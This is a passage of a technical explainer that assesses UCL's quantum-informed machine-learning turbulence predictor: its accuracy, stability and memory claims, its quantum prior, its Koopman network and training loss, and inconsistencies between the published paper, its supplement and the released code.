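# Accuracy, stability and memory results of UCL's quantum-informed turbulence predictor

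## The April 2026 claims and the terms needed to judge them

Quantum-informed machine learning (QIML) is a method for forecasting turbulence and other chaotic flows. An ordinary neural network makes the forecasts. Before the network trains, a small quantum circuit learns some of the flow's long-run statistics, which then serve as a target during training. Maida Wang, Xiao Xue, Mingyang Gao and Peter Coveney, of the Centre for Computational Science at University College London (UCL), published the method in *Science Advances* on 17 April 2026. A preprint appeared in July 2025.

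UCL announced the paper with claims that QIML's predictions were about a fifth more accurate, that they stayed stable over the long term, and that the method needed hundreds of times less memory. The accuracy claim is based on a comparison with an identical classical predictor, trained on the same data but without the quantum prior (Q-Prior), the quantum-learned patterns that QIML uses as an extra training target. The predictor without the Q-Prior is the plain Koopman model, named after the Koopman operator, a mathematical device at the centre of its design.

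A comparison of this kind isolates what the prior adds. It cannot show whether the forecast is good, since a poor forecast with a fifth less error may still be poor, or whether statistics from a conventional source would have helped just as much. The paper's abstract doesn't include the figure of a fifth, and instead reports gains of "up to" 17.25% and 29.36%. Highfield's *From Turbulence to Treatments*, an account for the Science Museum in London, gives these as 17% and 29%. "Memory" refers to the size of the stored priors relative to the raw simulation data, not to the memory needed to run a forecast.

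Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-informed machine learning for predicting spatiotemporal chaos with practical quantum advantage*, tested the method on three simulated systems of increasing difficulty:

- The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes one wavy quantity along a line, such as the shape of a flame front, which the team followed at 512 points.
- Kolmogorov flow is a two-dimensional fluid in a box with wrap-around edges, under a steady force that varies as a sine wave, on a grid of 64 by 64 points.
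- Turbulent channel flow is a three-dimensional stream between two walls, from which the predictor handles a single cross-section of 64 by 64 points that has no self-contained equation of its own.

### Why long forecasts fail

In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow exponentially:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{t/T_\Lambda}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial difference and $T_\Lambda$ is the Lyapunov time, over which an error grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. If a forecast starts with an error of 0.1%, the error is 2% after three Lyapunov times, 15% after five, and as large as the flow itself after seven, when growth levels off. Making the starting measurement ten times as precise extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

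Real turbulence behaves much like this. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran two full simulations of the same three-dimensional flow from starting states that differed by 0.1%. The difference grew by a factor of $e$ every 1.15 turnover times. A turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to rotate once. The two flows stayed closely correlated for seven turnover times and had largely lost that correlation after ten.

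A learned predictor has a further problem. It advances the flow by one step at a time, from one snapshot (the recorded state of the flow at one moment) to the next, and a long forecast feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Researchers call this a rollout. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics*, write it as

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = G(\hat{x}_{t+h-1}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = x_t$$

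where $G$ is the trained network, $x_t$ the true starting state and the hats mark predictions. After the first step the network never receives a true state again.

*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) splits the resulting error into two parts. Each step adds a fresh error $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor that depends on how sensitive the network is to changes in its input. In the simplest version, this factor is a single number $a$, and the error follows $e_{n+1} = \epsilon + a\,e_n$. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical predictors that all make a fresh error of 1% per step.

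| Factor $a$ | Error after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 1% | 16% | 57% | 164% |

All three are equally accurate over one step, and training usually optimises one-step accuracy. The factor $a$ is rarely examined. Ainslie and colleagues checked 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and found that networks that predict the next state directly tend to have factors well above one.

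Chaos does not explain every failed forecast. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a standard network blew up within about one turnover time because the network itself was unstable. Chaos alone would have turned a 5% error into about 14% over that period, but the energy of the failing forecast grew more than sevenfold. The team also searched for the small disturbance that grows most in a single step. The worst one they found for the true flow grew by a factor of 1.04, while the worst one for the network grew by a factor of 2.86 and pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

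Dai and colleagues distinguish three ways a rollout can fail. It can blow up, with energy growing without limit. It can freeze, so that successive snapshots hardly differ. It can also drift, meaning that the flow keeps moving and its total energy looks normal, but its finer statistics depart from the real ones. In one of their drifting forecasts, the enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid spins, reached twenty times its proper value. Coveney said that QIML counteracts drift and collapse to a static state in an interview published as the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre's *Better Forecasts and more detailed Models* (2026).

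Even so, long-term instability is not inevitable for classical methods. According to *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), learned predictors eventually diverge on any sufficiently difficult problem, but flows with steady long-run statistics permit quite long stable rollouts. All three of UCL's test systems have steady statistics, so a stability claim about them depends heavily on how good the competing models were.

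### Why the statistics count and not the path

*Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) states the usual position that no prediction of a chaotic system stays on the true path beyond a few Lyapunov times, so long-term predictions should target the statistics of the motion. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, but forecasters can predict the share of rainy afternoons in an average April quite well. Imperfect measurements shorten the time over which the path can be predicted. For the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, *Position* (2026) shows that runs from the same starting point separate quickly under 1% noise, and calls prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless under 10% noise.

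The mathematical object behind that share is the invariant measure, the distribution that says how often a chaotic system visits each of its possible states in the long run. If $T$ moves the system forward by one step and $A$ is any set of states, the measure $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu(T^{-1}(A)) = \mu(A)$$

The states that lead into $A$ have the same total probability as $A$, so a step forward leaves the overall distribution unchanged even though every state moves. A quantum prior captures only a small part of this distribution. The UCL team's June 2026 follow-up, *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), describes the original version as a single-site estimator, which cannot resolve how different places in the flow vary together.

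The follow-up also distinguishes two kinds of failure. A model cannot avoid losing the true path, but it can avoid leaving the attractor, the set of states that the real flow visits. Point-by-point error scores do not reveal the second failure.

They can even give the wrong forecast a better score. A realistic forecast that is uncorrelated with the true flow has a mean squared error of twice the flow's variance. A constant forecast of the average flow, with no turbulence in it, has half that error. Many researchers therefore use two sets of scores. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics from Noisy Time Series* (2025) measures how many Lyapunov times pass before the error exceeds a tolerance and, separately, how well the long-run distributions agree.

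UCL's results include both sorts of evidence. For Kolmogorov flow, Wang and colleagues ran forecasts of 1,000 steps, about two Lyapunov times, and judged them by their statistics, reasoning that nobody should expect a forecast to match the true path at that range. But their percentage cuts in the mean squared error of the predicted fields cover only the first 100 steps, a fifth of one Lyapunov time. "More accurate" and "stable for longer" therefore describe different stretches of the forecast. Two Lyapunov times is also not very long for a test of long-run behaviour. The test runs in *Physics is the Best Teacher* last 50, and the comparison leaves out the first five, though the system tested there has only three variables.

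### The yardsticks

Five quantities recur in the results. *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos with Practical Quantum Advantage* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, includes formulas for temporal autocorrelation and its error in its list of metrics, but none for the energy spectrum or turbulent kinetic energy. The formulas below for those two are the standard ones.

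**Mean squared error** is the average squared gap between prediction and truth over all $N$ values in the comparison:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{u}_i - u_i)^2$$

A percentage gain is the share of the mean squared error that adding the prior removes. Because this error is calculated from squared gaps, the percentages look larger than the improvement in the forecast. For example, cutting the mean squared error by 20% reduces its square root, the typical gap, by only about 11%.

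**The probability distribution of velocity** records how common each speed is, regardless of where or when it occurs. For a narrow band of width $\Delta v$,

$$p(v)\,\Delta v \approx \frac{\text{number of values between } v \text{ and } v+\Delta v}{\text{number of all values}}$$

For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the distribution counts 256,000 values, from 512 points over 500 steps. It helps reveal when a model produces too many extreme values. It doesn't reflect how the values are arranged in space, so randomly shuffling all the points in a snapshot would leave it unchanged.

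**The energy spectrum** supplies part of what the distribution lacks, by dividing the flow's energy among structures of different sizes:

$$E(k) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \le |\mathbf{q}| < k+1} \left\langle |\hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{q})|^2 \right\rangle$$

The flow is treated as a sum of waves, where $\hat{\mathbf{u}}(\mathbf{q})$ is the strength of the wave with wave vector $\mathbf{q}$ and the angle brackets denote an average over snapshots. The wave number $k$ counts how many waves fit across the domain, so low values correspond to large swirls and high values to fine detail. In turbulence, energy falls by orders of magnitude from the large scales to the smallest, so a squared error on the raw spectrum mostly measures the large swirls unless the analyst rescales it. This error can be low even when the fine detail is badly wrong. Dai and colleagues found an error of 304% near the smallest scales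 in one conventionally trained network.

**Turbulent kinetic energy** measures how strongly the flow fluctuates around its own time average at each point $\mathbf{x}$. In two dimensions, with velocity components $u$ and $v$,

$$K(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\langle u'^2\rangle + \langle v'^2\rangle\right), \qquad u' = u - \langle u\rangle, \quad v' = v - \langle v\rangle$$

where the brackets now denote averages over time. This is the yardstick that catches freezing. A forecast that repeats one realistic snapshot for ever can have a plausible velocity distribution and a plausible spectrum, yet its turbulent kinetic energy is zero everywhere.

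**Temporal autocorrelation** measures how long the flow at a given point continues to resemble its own past. Take a series of $N$ values and let $d_i$ be the amount by which the $i$-th value differs from the series' mean. For a delay of $k$ steps (here $k$ is a time lag, not a wave number),

$$C(k) = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

It starts at 1 for no delay and, in a chaotic flow, falls towards zero as the memory of the starting state fades. A predictor whose curve falls too fast is too erratic, and one whose curve falls too slowly is too sluggish. The UCL team condenses the mismatch into one number, the size of the difference between the predicted and true curves relative to the true one:

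$$E_r = \frac{\lVert C_{\text{true}} - C_{\text{pred}}\rVert_2}{\lVert C_{\text{true}}\rVert_2}$$

### Qubits, shots and emulators

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a weighted combination of 0 and 1, $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$, and measuring it yields 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$. A register of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ possible readouts, each with its own probability, so 10 qubits have 1,024 and 15 have 32,768. A shot is one run of the circuit followed by one measurement. It yields a single string of zeros and ones, so the probabilities have to be estimated by counting the results of many shots. Wang and colleagues used 20,000 shots per training round, which averages about 20 per possible readout with 10 qubits and fewer than one with 15. The measured distribution is therefore bound to be rough, but the team found that cutting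 the number to 8,000 changed the final model's performance by less than 5%. An emulator is a program on an ordinary computer that calculates what an ideal, noise-free quantum circuit would output. This is easy for 15 qubits, whose full state is a list of 32,768 complex numbers. The team trained the priors for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow on emulators alone. For turbulent channel flow, it also used a real quantum processor, running 10 qubits of IQM's 20-qubit superconducting chip, Garnet.

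## How the predictor is built and trained

The UCL team trains QIML in two separate stages, first the quantum circuit and then the neural network that makes the forecasts.

### The quantum circuit

The circuit is a Born machine, a type of random generator. Training adjusts how often each possible readout, or bit-string, comes up. The technique is older than QIML. The tutorial *Quantum Circuit Born Machines* (Dahale, 2024) applies it to small images of bars and stripes and to a mixture of bell curves, using PennyLane, the software that the UCL team also used.

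All $n$ qubits start at 0 and pass through $L$ layers of gates. According to the preprint's supplement, each layer rotates every qubit about three different axes in turn, then applies controlled-Z gates between neighbouring qubits. The angle of every rotation is adjustable. The controlled-Z gates have no adjustable parameters, but they entangle the qubits, so the readouts of different qubits can be correlated.

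| System | Qubits | Layers | Adjustable angles | Possible bit-strings | Values in one snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 10 | 4 | 120 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 10 | 6 | 180 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Channel flow (emulator) | 15 | 6 | 240 | 32,768 | 4,096 |

Using three angles per qubit in each layer gives exactly the counts of 120 and 180. For channel flow, the same calculation gives 270, but the published text reports 240 and a table in the supplement reports about 300. The difference hardly matters for the results, since all of these circuits are tiny compared with typical neural networks.

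The Born rule gives the probability of measuring a particular bit-string $x$:

$$p_\theta(x) = \left|\langle x|\,U(\theta)\,|0\rangle^{\otimes n}\right|^2$$

$|0\rangle^{\otimes n}$ is the starting state with every qubit at 0, $\theta$ is the set of all the angles, and $U(\theta)$ is the combined effect of all the gates. The expression between the vertical bars is the amplitude of $x$ in the final state, a complex number whose squared magnitude is the probability of $x$. The full set of these probabilities is the quantum prior.

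Training starts from random angles. In each round, the computer collects $M$ bit-strings by measuring the circuit and draws $N$ more from the flow data. It then scores the difference between the two collections and changes the angles to reduce the score. In the published Methods, Wang and colleagues say that each bit-string drawn from the flow labels a location on the grid, and that locations with faster flow come up more often. Other passages describe these bit-strings differently, and the conflict affects what the network can learn from the prior.

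The score is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}}(\theta) = \left\lVert \bar\phi_{\text{flow}} - \bar\phi_{\text{circuit}}\right\rVert_{\mathcal{H}}^{2}, \qquad \bar\phi_{\text{flow}} = \frac{\phi(x_1)+\dots+\phi(x_N)}{N}, \qquad \bar\phi_{\text{circuit}} = \frac{\phi(\tilde{x}_1)+\dots+\phi(\tilde{x}_M)}{M}$$

The $x_i$ are samples from the flow and the $\tilde{x}_j$ are samples from the circuit. The function $\phi$ turns each sample into a list of features, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the space that contains those lists. The loss is the squared distance between the two average lists. If the only feature were the sample's numerical value, the loss would depend only on the difference between the two means. Adding the square of the value would make it depend on the spreads as well. The team uses a $\phi$ with enough features that, given unlimited samples, the loss is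 zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The computer never has to write out the features. It needs only a kernel $k(x,x') = \langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, which scores how similar two samples are. Multiplying out the square leaves three averages over pairs of samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(\tilde{x},\tilde{x}') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,\tilde{x})$$

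The loss depends on the average similarity within the flow data, within the circuit's output, and between the two. When the circuit produces the wrong bit-strings, the average similarity between its output and the data falls and the loss rises.

This loss suits a quantum circuit because it requires only samples, and measurements provide only samples. A loss that compared the probabilities one by one would need a good estimate of each, and 20,000 shots are too few for that with 15 qubits. As the number of qubits grows, the gradients of such losses also tend to become too small to guide the optimiser. The MMD loss can avoid this problem if its kernel is broad enough.

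The team uses flow data only to compute the loss, not as input to the circuit. This avoids the slow step of loading a large classical dataset into a quantum state, which is an obstacle for many quantum learning methods.

The sources differ on how many rounds this training takes. The published Methods give 50, the supplement also mentions 400 to 500, and the example commands in the README of Wang and colleagues' code use 300 or 500. The figure of 50 may apply only to the real quantum processor, since it appears in the passages about hardware.

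### An example with two qubits

Suppose that a flow has four grid cells with speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two qubits have four possible readouts, one for each cell. The speeds add up to 10, so the location-based description gives these target probabilities:

| Bit-string | Speed | Target probability | Uniform circuit | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 01 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
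| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The simplest kernel is 1 for identical bit-strings and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the MMD loss equals the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. A circuit that produces all four bit-strings equally often then has a loss of 0.05.

Rotations can remove most of that loss. Without entanglement the two qubits are independent, so the probability of each bit-string is the product of two probabilities, one for each qubit. If the first qubit reads 0 with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.4, the circuit produces the last column of the table and the loss falls to 0.0016. No independent pair of qubits can match the target exactly, because independence would require $0.1 \times 0.4$ to equal $0.2 \times 0.3$. Removing the remaining error requires correlated qubits, which the entangling gates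 make possible. An ordinary list of four numbers stores this kind of correlation just as well, so it isn't specifically quantum.

### Freezing the circuit

Once the circuit is trained, its angles stay fixed. Wang and colleagues say they train it separately because present devices are too small and noisy to train the quantum and classical parts together. They mention a feedback loop between the two parts in one passage of the supplement, but both algorithms they write out run only from the circuit to the network.

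Once frozen, the prior is a fixed list of probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues' README, the training script for each system reads its prior from a NumPy array file. The quantum processor or emulator therefore has no role in the 500 rounds of classical training that follow.

### The Koopman network

The forecasting network rests on an idea about how to describe a complicated system. Let $f$ be the true rule that moves the flow forward by one step, and let $g$ be any quantity that one could measure from a snapshot, such as the speed at one point or the total energy. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns $g$ into the value that the same measurement will have one step later:

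$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(f(x))$$

The rule $f$ may be highly nonlinear, but $\mathcal{K}$ is always linear. Adding two measurements and then moving the flow forward gives the same result as moving it forward and then adding them.

A small system shows how this helps. Let $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t$ and $y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + x_t^2$. The square makes the system nonlinear. Now treat $w = x^2$ as a third quantity, which follows the rule $w_{t+1} = 0.81\,w_t$. The three quantities together obey

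$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ w \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ w \end{pmatrix}_{t}$$

so a single matrix now advances the whole system. For a chaotic flow, no finite list of measurements makes the description exactly linear. The network instead searches for a list that works approximately. It has three parts:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(u_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = K z_t, \qquad \hat{u}_{t+1} = \mathrm{dec}(z_{t+1})$$

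The encoder converts the snapshot $u_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, the matrix $K$ advances the list by one step, and the decoder converts the result back into a predicted snapshot $\hat{u}_{t+1}$.

The supplement by Wang and colleagues describes the layout for the two-dimensional systems. Each input snapshot has one value at each point of a 64 by 64 grid. A convolutional layer, which combines neighbouring values, expands this to 32 values per point. Three blocks of transformer layers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, then shrink the grid to 32 by 32, 8 by 8 and 2 by 2, while increasing the number of values per point to 128. This reduces the original 4,096 values to 512. A dense matrix that advances 512 values has about 262,000 entries. The decoder repeats the encoder's steps in reverse.

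The team also trains $K$ to be nearly unitary, which for a matrix of real numbers means $K^\top K = I$, where $K^\top$ is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged and $I$ is the identity matrix. A matrix with this property preserves the length of every list that it multiplies:

$$\lVert Kz\rVert^2 = z^\top K^\top K z = \lVert z\rVert^2$$

Small departures build up quickly. If $K$ stretched the list by 1% at every step, the list would be about 21,000 times as long after the 1,000 steps of the Kolmogorov test. Its length would fall almost to zero if $K$ shrank it by 1% at every step instead.

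The error factor $a$ from Ainslie and colleagues' analysis is exactly 1 for a unitary $K$, so $K$ neither amplifies nor damps an existing error. But $K$ is only the middle part of the network, and every step of a rollout also passes through the encoder and decoder, either of which can amplify errors. The encoder and decoder also have to produce the chaos, since repeated multiplication by a fixed unitary matrix can only produce a combination of steady rotations.

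Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the statistics of the encoded lists does not guarantee that the decoded flow has the right statistics. The prior is meant to address this by acting directly on the predicted flow. In the June 2026 follow-up, they describe the Koopman part as handling the motion and the prior as handling the long-run distribution.

### The training loss

The network trains on pairs of successive snapshots. The published loss has four terms:

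$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unitary}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{MMD}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}}$$

| Term | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $\lVert \hat{u}_{t+1} - u_{t+1}\rVert^2$ | A wrong next snapshot |
| Unitarity | $\lVert K^\top K - I\rVert_F^2$ | Encoded lists that grow or shrink from step to step |
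| Kullback–Leibler | $\sum_x \hat{q}(x)\,\ln\dfrac{\hat{q}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$ | Outcomes that are much more common in the prediction than in the prior |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | $\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\hat{q}}\,\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\phi(x)\rVert_{\mathcal{H}}^2$ | A distribution with the wrong spread or shape |

The subscript $F$ means that the unitarity term sums the squares of all the matrix entries. The distribution $\hat{q}$ comes from the predicted snapshot, and $p_\theta$ is the frozen prior. The MMD formula, which trained the circuit in the first stage by moving it towards the flow data, here moves the network's predictions towards the circuit.

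The weights $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{MMD}}$ set how strongly the prior influences training, and the team chose them by trial. Setting both to zero gives the plain Koopman model. The supplement ends with a slightly different formula, which omits the unitarity term and adds a "peak loss" for channel flow.

In the four-cell example, suppose that the network predicts the same speed everywhere, so that $\hat{q}$ is 0.25 in each cell. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is

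$$0.25\left(\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1} + \ln\frac{0.25}{0.2} + \ln\frac{0.25}{0.3} + \ln\frac{0.25}{0.4}\right) \approx 0.12$$

A prediction with speeds in the right proportions would have zero penalty. Training would therefore adjust the network to predict slower flow in the first two cells and faster flow in the others, even without comparing the prediction with the true snapshot.

Wang and colleagues first tried the Kullback–Leibler term without the MMD term. They report that the predictions matched the overall shape of the distribution but often settled into a "low-variance mean-field solution", a smooth flow close to the average with too little variation and fine detail.

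A possible reason is that the penalty weights every mismatch by $\hat{q}$, the prediction's own distribution. It therefore penalises values that are rare under the prior heavily, and values that the prediction leaves out very little. For bell-shaped distributions, a prediction with twice the correct spread has a penalty of 0.81, while one with half the correct spread has a penalty of only 0.32. The penalty thus favours predictions that are too smooth over ones that vary too much. The reconstruction term adds to this bias, since squared errors favour averaged flows.

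The MMD term adds a separate penalty for the missing spread. It also accounts for how far probability has been misplaced. The Kullback–Leibler term compares the probabilities of each outcome separately, so its penalty is the same whether misplaced probability is one bin away or a hundred. The MMD term's kernel treats nearby outcomes as similar, which gives the optimiser a smoother path towards the right shape.

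According to the algorithm in the preprint, the computer calculates $\hat{q}$ from a prediction one step ahead of a true snapshot. It doesn't run the network for hundreds of steps during training and check the statistics of the result. The prior therefore corrects the statistics of single steps and can only support long-run stability indirectly. This is a limitation, because a network could satisfy every term of the loss and still drift in a rollout. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues apply the prior directly to the statistics of rolled-out forecasts. Their weather model compares the forecast's covariance over a sliding window of time with a target from the prior.

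Forecasting uses only the encoder, the matrix and the decoder. It doesn't use a quantum device or the prior, which appears only in the training loss. QIML and the plain Koopman model are therefore the same size and take the same time to run. They differ only in their trained weights.

### What the prior represents

The paper and its supplement describe the distribution that the circuit learns in two incompatible ways. In one, as in the four-cell example, each bit-string stands for a location, and its probability is proportional to the speed there. In the other, the distribution is a histogram of velocities, with one bit-string for each narrow band.

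These targets would correct different errors. Suppose the network predicts speeds of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the four cells instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is about 0.46 with a location map but zero with a histogram, because the same four speeds occur equally often, so only the location map can correct the arrangement of the flow. If the network instead doubles every correct speed, the location map stays the same because each cell still has the same share of the total. The histogram does change, so it can correct the flow's overall strength, which the location map can't.

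The published Methods support the location map. Wang and colleagues write that each bit-string corresponds to exactly one spatial coordinate and that its probability approximates the normalised speed at that point. The supplement gives a matching procedure for drawing the training samples. A location map is also easier to use in training, because dividing each speed by the total is a smooth operation. Histogram counts change in jumps, so the code would need a smoothed version of them to calculate gradients.

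However, a one-to-one match requires as many bit-strings as grid points, and the numbers differ for all three systems on the stated grids. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit has twice as many bit-strings as grid points, the Kolmogorov circuit a quarter as many, and the 15-qubit channel-flow circuit eight times as many. The team could have resampled the flows to other grids, but no square grid would fit the channel-flow circuit, because it has 32,768 bit-strings, which is not a square number.

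A location map would also be nearly useless for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The equation has the same form everywhere along a line whose ends join up, so in the long run the average size of the wave should be the same at every point, and the map would be flat. Using it as a training target would push each prediction towards equal values everywhere, even though a chaotic wave varies from point to point.

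The histogram avoids both problems. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues say they made the target distributions by sorting velocity fields into one-dimensional histograms with 1,024 to 32,768 bins, matching the number of bit-strings that 10 to 15 qubits provide. They also built a conventional neural network as a rival source of priors. It learns the distribution of individual speeds, and they state that it has the same target quantity as the quantum circuit. The peak loss for channel flow also compares the fullest bins of two histograms.

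The released code also suggests that the original scripts calculated a histogram. In the README, Wang and colleagues list the prior files for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow under names that contain "pdf", the usual abbreviation for probability density function. In the follow-up, they train a new prior of the same single-site type for channel flow, and it constrains only the overall distribution of velocity. File names and a later experiment cannot prove what the original scripts did, but the histogram is the more likely reading. It also fits the published results better, since the velocity distribution is one of the things the prior is supposed to improve.

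Neither version is an invariant measure, which is a distribution over whole flow states. A snapshot of Kolmogorov flow contains 4,096 values. Even if each value could only be "high" or "low", there would be $2^{4096}$ possible snapshots, a number with more than 1,200 digits, but the circuit distinguishes only 1,024 outcomes. In Dahale's bars-and-stripes example, each qubit stands for one pixel, so a bit-string describes a complete image and the circuit learns which images are possible. A bit-string in QIML only labels a bin or a place. The team's theoretical argument for a quantum advantage concerns a different and much harder task, in which bit-strings encode entire states.

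This also limits what entanglement can contribute. Wang and colleagues say that it allows the prior to capture complex, non-local correlations in the flow. But if the qubits encode the number of a histogram bin in binary, entanglement can only correlate the digits of that number. It helps the circuit produce a distribution with the right peaks and tails, but doesn't capture how the flow in one place relates to the flow in another. If the prior is instead a location map, the digits describe a position, and the prior still gives only one average speed for each place.

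The follow-up adds the missing information by assigning a separate group of qubits to each of two locations. Wang and colleagues report that a channel-flow model with a single-site prior reached 89.5% agreement with unseen data over one step, and 93.4% after they added a constraint for pairs of points. The two figures come from successive stages of one training run, so longer training may explain part of the gain, although the team says the first stage had converged. Constraints on groups of four, six and eight points then made almost no difference, with agreement averaging 93.6% over three runs that ranged from 92.7% to 94.6%.

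### One prior or many

It is also unclear how many priors each system has. The main text describes a circuit that the team trains once, and the predictor's training algorithm takes a single distribution as input. But in the supplement's storage calculations, Wang and colleagues count 1,200 circuits for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (one per simulated trajectory), 595 for channel flow (one per snapshot), and 320 for Kolmogorov flow (the number of snapshots in one of the 40 trajectories).

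The README suggests how these accounts may fit together. The circuit script for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation takes a number of trajectories as a setting (500 in the example), and a separate post-processing script then loads the trained circuits. Wang and colleagues describe the folder containing this post-processing script as a place for aggregation and analysis. The predictor script for this equation reads only one prior file. The team therefore most likely trains a circuit for each trajectory, combines their distributions into one, and trains the network against the result. The other two predictor scripts also read one file each, but the README doesn't describe a similar combining step for them.

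Combining data from many snapshots makes statistical sense, because a single snapshot shows only one moment of the flow's long-run behaviour. A channel-flow snapshot has 36,864 values at its full resolution of 192 by 192, or about one for each of the histogram's 32,768 bins, so a histogram of one snapshot is mostly noise. A Kuramoto–Sivashinsky trajectory, which the team reduced to 256 moments in time at 128 points, provides 32 values for each of 1,024 bins, and several hundred trajectories together would give a smooth curve.

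The code and the paper also differ on the number of qubits used for Kolmogorov flow. The paper reports 10, but the README's example command uses 15, and the name of the prior file also contains 15. If the published results came from that file, the target had 32 times as many bins as the paper states.

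## Accuracy on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation

Both percentages in the paper's abstract, 17.25% and 29.36%, come from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the simplest of the three test systems. The gains on Kolmogorov flow are smaller. Wang and colleagues report no comparable percentage for channel flow.

### The equation

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is

$$\partial_t u = -\nu\,\partial_x^2 u - \mu\,\partial_x^4 u - u\,\partial_x u$$

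where $u(x,t)$ is the value at position $x$ and time $t$, which the team treats as a velocity, and $\partial_t$ and $\partial_x$ denote derivatives in time and along the line. The line has length $L$ and its ends join up. Wang and colleagues set $\nu$ and $\mu$ to 1.

The second-derivative term feeds ripples and the fourth-derivative term damps them. A faint ripple with wave number $k$, and therefore wavelength $2\pi/k$, grows or shrinks as $e^{\sigma t}$, with

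$$\sigma = k^2 - k^4$$

| Wavelength | Growth from second derivative | Damping from fourth derivative | Net rate $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1 | 0.06 | 0.004 | +0.06 |
| 8.9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 6.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 4 | 16 | −12 |

Ripples longer than about 6.3 grow, fastest at a wavelength of 8.9, and shorter ones die out. On their own, these two terms would make the long ripples grow for ever. The nonlinear term $u\,\partial_x u$ prevents this. It makes high parts of the wave travel faster than low parts, so the wave steepens, and a steep wave contains short ripples that the fourth-derivative term can damp. Multiplying the equation by $u$ and integrating along the line gives the energy balance:

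$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \frac{u^2}{2}\,dx = \int (\partial_x u)^2\,dx - \int (\partial_x^2 u)^2\,dx$$

The nonlinear term has dropped out, because it only moves energy from one wavelength to another.

On a long enough line, many growing waves interact. Crests merge and new ones appear at irregular places and times, although nothing in the equation is random. This chaos in both space and time needs only one dimension, so simulating it takes little computation. Researchers can make the problem harder by lengthening the line. A line of length $L$ has room for about $L/2\pi$ growing waves, with none if $L$ is below 6.3 and 15 if $L$ is 100.

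With $\nu$ and $\mu$ fixed, only $L$ determines how complicated the motion is. Wang and colleagues state neither $L$ nor the time between frames in their accounts of this experiment. They generated the data with JAX-CFD, a community simulation code. Wang, Xue and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint, *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos*, that the same dataset had already been used to test DySLIM, a classical method that trains predictors to preserve invariant measures.

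### The experiment

The dataset has 1,200 trajectories, each with 2,000 frames at 512 points. The team used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They probably kept trajectories whole, with 960 for training and 120 each for validation and testing. They describe the split as chronological, which could mean that they cut each trajectory in time, but that would leave only 200 test frames per trajectory, too few to check a forecast of 500 steps.

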